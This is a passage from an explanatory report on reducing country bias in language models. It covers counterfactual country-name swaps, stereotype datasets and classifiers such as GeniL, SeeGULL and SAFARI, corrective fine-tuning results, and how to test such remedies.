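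The method would swap the names Arvenia and Tolmark in half of the documents. Tolmark would keep 1,500 of its 3,000 sentences about corruption and gain 250 from Arvenia. Each country would then have 1,750 such sentences out of 10,000, or 17.5%. This would close the gap, but partly by making Arvenia look more corrupt. The result would be the same even if Tolmark really had six times as much bribery.

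### Why countries are harder

Swapping gendered words in a text can produce nonsense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats an example in which a man has hot flashes because of menopause. Swapping country names is riskier because many more facts are specific to a country than to a gender. For example, a sentence about Norway's fjords becomes absurd if "Norway" is replaced with "Chad", which has no coast.

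A swap can also produce a sentence that is plausible but false. If an audit in Tolmark found missing funds, changing "Tolmark's audit found missing funds" to "Arvenia's audit found missing funds" gives the edited corpus a false report of a scandal in Arvenia, which a model may learn as fact. Most news about a country describes real events, unlike an example sentence about a woman in a kitchen, which usually describes nobody in particular.

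Other words also identify the country. An article about Algeria may mention Algiers, dinars and several ministers, so changing only "Algeria" to "Sweden" would give Sweden Algeria's capital, currency and ministers. Changing everything would require a list of counterparts for every pair of countries, and many things have no counterpart. Grammar adds more work in some languages. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) explains that in inflected languages, an editor also has to find and change the words that refer to the same person. Changing the country in a French text would similarly mean changing "au Maroc" (in Morocco) to "en Suède" (in Sweden) and making any adjectives agree.

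### A rule for settled judgements

A more careful rule would swap a name only if the passage supports a judgement of the country or its officials and gives enough evidence to settle that judgement no matter where the events took place.

| Sentence | Does the text settle a judgement? | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Tolmark's audit found missing funds, and the finance minister admitted taking them. | Yes, the minister's conduct was corrupt in any country | Swaps the name |
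| Tolmark's fjords attract a million visitors a year. | No, it states a fact about Tolmark | Keeps the name |
| As usual with Tolmark, the figures can't be trusted. | No, it gives a judgement without evidence | Keeps the name and flags the sentence for review |

Swapping the last sentence would only give another country the same insult.

The rule would still falsify the story about the minister if the story is true. A curator could avoid this by adding invented passages to the corpus as openly fictional exercises, like those in the name-swap tests. The curator could also move the real story to an invented country, which would teach the reasoning without accusing Arvenia, but the corpus would lose a true report about Tolmark.

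The rule would also do little to change the overall association. Suppose a fifth of the sentences about corruption contain enough evidence, 600 for Tolmark and 100 for Arvenia. Swapping half of these would lower Tolmark's share from 30% to about 28% and raise Arvenia's from 5% to about 7%, leaving most of the gap in place. Blanket swapping would close the gap but add many false statements to the corpus. The rule's main benefit would be to train the model to judge by the evidence.

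### What training on swaps has achieved

Published research doesn't seem to include a language model trained on a corpus edited this way for countries. The closest experiment is by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, who used swaps in training but didn't edit the corpus. They first trained one model on English news and another on Wikipedia. They then continued training on documents that contained sensitive words such as country names. At each country's name, the training program substituted another country, compared the model's internal state for the two versions, and penalised the difference:

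total penalty = ordinary prediction penalty + λ × difference between the two versions.

A larger λ puts more weight on equal treatment. One version of the method compared the whole internal state, and another compared only the part that a sentiment classifier relied on.

The researchers tested ten countries for which the original model tended to write especially positive or negative text, including Syria, Libya, Denmark and Iceland. The models continued openings such as "People from Libya are" 1,000 times each, and classifiers scored the sentiment. The penalty narrowed the gaps between countries, and a larger λ generally narrowed them further. In human ratings of 50 continuations each of "Libya is" and "Iceland is", the gap fell from 0.291 to 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1.

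The table shows what happened to the text under the sentiment version of the penalty.

| Model and penalty | Perplexity | Continuations related to the opening | Continuations that mention the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, none | 17.9 | 33.9% | 23.0% |
| News, λ = 10 | 17.9 | 33.7% | 21.7% |
| News, λ = 1,000 | 18.1 | 23.7% | 12.8% |
| Wikipedia, none | 18.9 | 49.5% | 31.1% |
| Wikipedia, λ = 1,000 | 19.5 | 24.2% | 2.1% |

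With a strong penalty, the Wikipedia model almost stopped writing about the country in question, yet its perplexity barely changed. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the damage. Huang and colleagues point out that a model could score as perfectly fair on their measure by ignoring the country's name. They didn't test whether the models retained facts about the ten countries.

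*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025), a newer study, tested edits to text about other groups. Its system removes strongly worded stereotypes about gender, religion or age, then swaps group names in the remaining sentences, checking that each swap is grammatical and makes sense in context. Finished models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned, or trained further, on the edited text, but they didn't consistently improve on bias tests. Editing a pretraining corpus might still work, because a short run of extra training may be too weak to undo what a model learned from trillions of tokens.

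Models trained on edited examples can also learn too narrow a pattern. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied small edits that change the right answer. One task is to decide whether a statement follows from a description. If the description is of two children eating pizza, changing "eating" to "drinking" in the statement makes it false. A model trained only on edits like this may learn to rely on verbs and then miss a change from "two" to "three".

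In one test, a model trained on examples edited by inserting words scored 79% on new examples of the same kind, but 55% on examples edited by adding or removing a negation. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69% on the negation examples. In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, training on edits makes a model worse than training without them if the edits cover less than about 77% of the useful signal. Training on more kinds of edit improved results on a different dataset.

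These results don't transfer directly to country swaps, which are supposed to leave the right answer unchanged. But a model trained only on swapped funding claims might become fairer about funding and stay biased about humanitarian crises. A curator could reduce this risk by covering many subjects and by adding pairs in which the country stays the same but the evidence changes. If Tolmark can produce its receipts in one passage but not in the other, the model has to use the evidence to get both verdicts right.

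### Marking sentences that generalise

A curator could look for sentences that stereotype a country's people instead of editing every sentence that mentions the country. In *GeniL*, Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) separate sentences that promote a generalisation from those that only mention one. "As French they must be rude" promotes the idea that French people are rude, while "people think the French are very rude" only mentions it. "My French friends think I am rude" also contains "French" and "rude" but makes no generalisation.

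The researchers started with pairs of a group and an attribute, such as "French" and "rude", and searched a multilingual web corpus for sentences that contained both. They collected about 51,000 sentences in nine languages and had three people label each one. Only 5.9% of the sentences generalised about the group. A filter that deleted every sentence containing a listed pair would remove about 16 harmless sentences for each generalisation.

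The team then trained classifiers to find the generalisations automatically. The table gives results for the one based on PaLM 2, a Google model. Its score combines the share of generalisations it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100, and one that guesses scores about the percentage in the second column.

| Language | Sentences that generalise | Sentences that promote a generalisation | Classifier score |
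|---|---|---|---|
| French | 8.0% | 5.7% | 75.6 |
| Spanish | 3.5% | 2.0% | 68.5 |
| English | 7.7% | 6.0% | 67.3 |
| Hindi | 1.9% | 1.3% | 64.9 |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 3.8% | 63.0 |
| Malay | 7.7% | 3.7% | 57.9 |
| Arabic | 5.1% | 2.3% | 46.5 |
| Indonesian | 2.5% | 1.7% | 43.2 |
| Bengali | 8.7% | 5.1% | 17.8 |

The Bengali classifier is only about twice as good as guessing. Training on English examples alone lowered the overall score from 57.9 to 46.4, and adding machine translations of them didn't help. People agreed less about Bengali, Indonesian and Arabic sentences than about the others, so the task may be harder in those languages or the labels less reliable. A developer who used this tool to filter text in all nine languages would clean the French text much better than the Bengali.

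Davani and colleagues suggest that dataset curators may need to deal with both promotions and mentions. Many mentions report or criticise prejudice, so removing them loses useful text. If they are kept, however, a next-word predictor is still trained on text that puts the group and the attribute together. One compromise would be to delete promotions that contain no other information and keep mentions that name who holds the belief.

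The method covers only explicit generalisations about people within a single sentence. It would miss a claim that Tolmark's ministries always lie, because that claim is about a government. It would also keep accurate reports of Tolmark's trial, even if there were far too many.

### Lists of known stereotypes

The pairs in GeniL come from *SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), which contains 25,861 stereotypes about nationalities and regional groups in 20 languages. PaLM 2 generated candidate pairs, and three local annotators in each country marked the ones they recognised as stereotypes. The annotators didn't add their own, so the dataset lacks widespread beliefs that the model didn't generate.

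The annotations show how much stereotypes depend on place, even within one language, which a single worldwide list would not capture. Brazilian and Portuguese annotators judged the same 1,138 pairs in Portuguese, and 75% of the pairs were recognised by at least two of the three annotators in Brazil, compared with only 45% in Portugal. For Bengali, all three annotators in Bangladesh recognised the stereotype that Venezuelans are corrupt, compared with one of three in India.

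Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected stereotypes directly from local people. Interviewers telephoned 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, spoke to them in their preferred language, and asked each for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their country. Participants also rated how offensive and how widespread each one was. This produced 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 native languages. The Swahili part shares only four group names with the Swahili part of SeeGULL Multilingual and adds 168 new ones, which suggests that generating stereotypes with a model misses a lot.

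The interviews also had limits. Interviewers wrote down all but the Swahili answers in English, and linguists later translated them back. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English. More than half of the English entries are about ethnic groups within the four countries, so the dataset contains much less about how people see foreign countries.

Both teams used their lists to test models. In SeeGULL Multilingual's test, models had to choose which of four groups fitted a description such as "orderly", or answer that they were unsure. PaLM 2 picked the stereotyped group 61% of the time and Mixtral 21%. Always picking one of the four groups at random would give 25%, so Mixtral's result isn't clear evidence of stereotyping. Verma and colleagues tested whether six commercial models would infer a person's group from an attribute alone, or an attribute from the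 group alone. In English, the models endorsed between 19% and 36% of the Kenyan stereotypes tested, and between 2.5% and 16% of the South African ones.

Curators can use a stereotype list to find sentences worth checking and to see which groups a filter overlooks, but the list can't show whether a sentence endorses the stereotype, whether a claim about a government is true, or how often the corpus repeats it. Bhutani and colleagues intend their list for evaluation. The SAFARI team suggests using its list to generate counterfactual training data, but hasn't tested this. A developer who uses the same list to edit the corpus and test the model may get a good score while unlisted stereotypes remain, so reserving part of the list for testing would be safer.

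### Corrective fine-tuning

Developers can also try to correct a finished model. Prompting takes the fewest resources, but asking for an unbiased answer barely changed the models' choices in tests by Salnikov and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues found that such requests can make models overlook real differences. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, September 2026) reports the results of fine-tuning a model on the groups it imitates worst.

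They had three models answer a World Values Survey question, how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 types of person, defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. The researchers compared the answers with those of real people:

distance = (|P(1) − Q(1)| + |P(2) − Q(2)| + … + |P(9) − Q(9)|) / 9,

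where P(k) is the share of real people who answered k or lower, and Q(k) is the model's share. The distance is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution. If everyone in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 7, it would be 3/9, or 0.33.

The researchers then selected each model's five worst-matched groups and fine-tuned the model on those groups' most common answers to other survey questions, leaving out religion. For Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, all five groups were American. For Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, all five were Chinese. They couldn't fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 in their setup. The table shows the average change in distance; negative numbers are improvements.

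| Groups | Bielik, trained on American groups | Qwen, trained on Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik's training seems to have raised its answers for everyone. The real averages were 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China, so higher answers improved the match with Slovaks and made it much worse for most Chinese groups. After training, Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all older Chinese people. Averaged over the 58 groups it hadn't trained on, the distance rose by only 0.019, which wasn't statistically significant, so the problem became clear only when the researchers looked at each country separately.

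It isn't clear why Qwen got worse at imitating even its target groups, but Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect its small size or earlier post-training. Training on only the most common answer may also have contributed, because it teaches a model one typical reply, while the distance measures the whole spread of replies. The study used only one question and three countries, and it measured how well models imitate people, not how favourably they judge a country. Still, a developer who trained a model to trust Tolmark's ministries more could easily make it trust every ministry more, including dishonest ones.

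### Testing a remedy

A remedy for country bias has to pass three tests together. When the text settles the question, swapping country names should change the model's answers less than before. The model should still answer factual questions about each country correctly, and it should still treat countries differently when the evidence warrants it. A model that ignored country names would pass the first test but couldn't identify which country has fjords, and an unchanged model would do as well as before on the other two.

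No published study appears to have run all three on countries, although several have run one or two.

| Study and remedy | Less change under country swaps | Country facts kept | Warranted differences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, penalty in training | Tested, for sentiment | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mahbub and colleagues, added praise in the prompt | Tested, with mixed results | Not tested | Not tested |
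| Fan and colleagues, removing publishers | Not tested | General knowledge only | Not tested |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, source labels | Not tested | Tested, on questions whose answers depend on the country | Partly tested, on opinions and social norms |
| Wang and colleagues, instructions to be unbiased | Not tested | Partly tested, with few questions about countries | Tested, with few questions about countries |
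| Czolgowski and Iyasele, fine-tuning on surveys | Not tested | Not tested | Partly tested, on whether answers fit each country's survey |

The name-swap passages should contain decisive evidence, and researchers should report raw probabilities. The fact questions should include unflattering facts, because a remedy that removed a model's knowledge of Tolmark's trial would have removed too much. To test for warranted differences, researchers could use cases like the two finance ministries, where the model should still rate the ministry with the better record as more credible if the evidence is weak.

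A model fine-tuned on edited text should be compared with a copy of the original model that received the same amount of training on unedited text. Görge and colleagues criticise studies that use the original model itself as the control, because any extra training can change a model's answers.

Results for individual countries will be noisy. If a model knows 80% of the facts about a country and the test has 100 questions, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a small loss of knowledge could go unnoticed. Cutting the error to 1 point would take about 1,600 questions, which may be more than anyone could write about a country that has very little text about it. Asking both models the same questions would reduce the noise. Researchers could also pool the countries with the least coverage, though a pooled average could hide a serious loss in any one of them.
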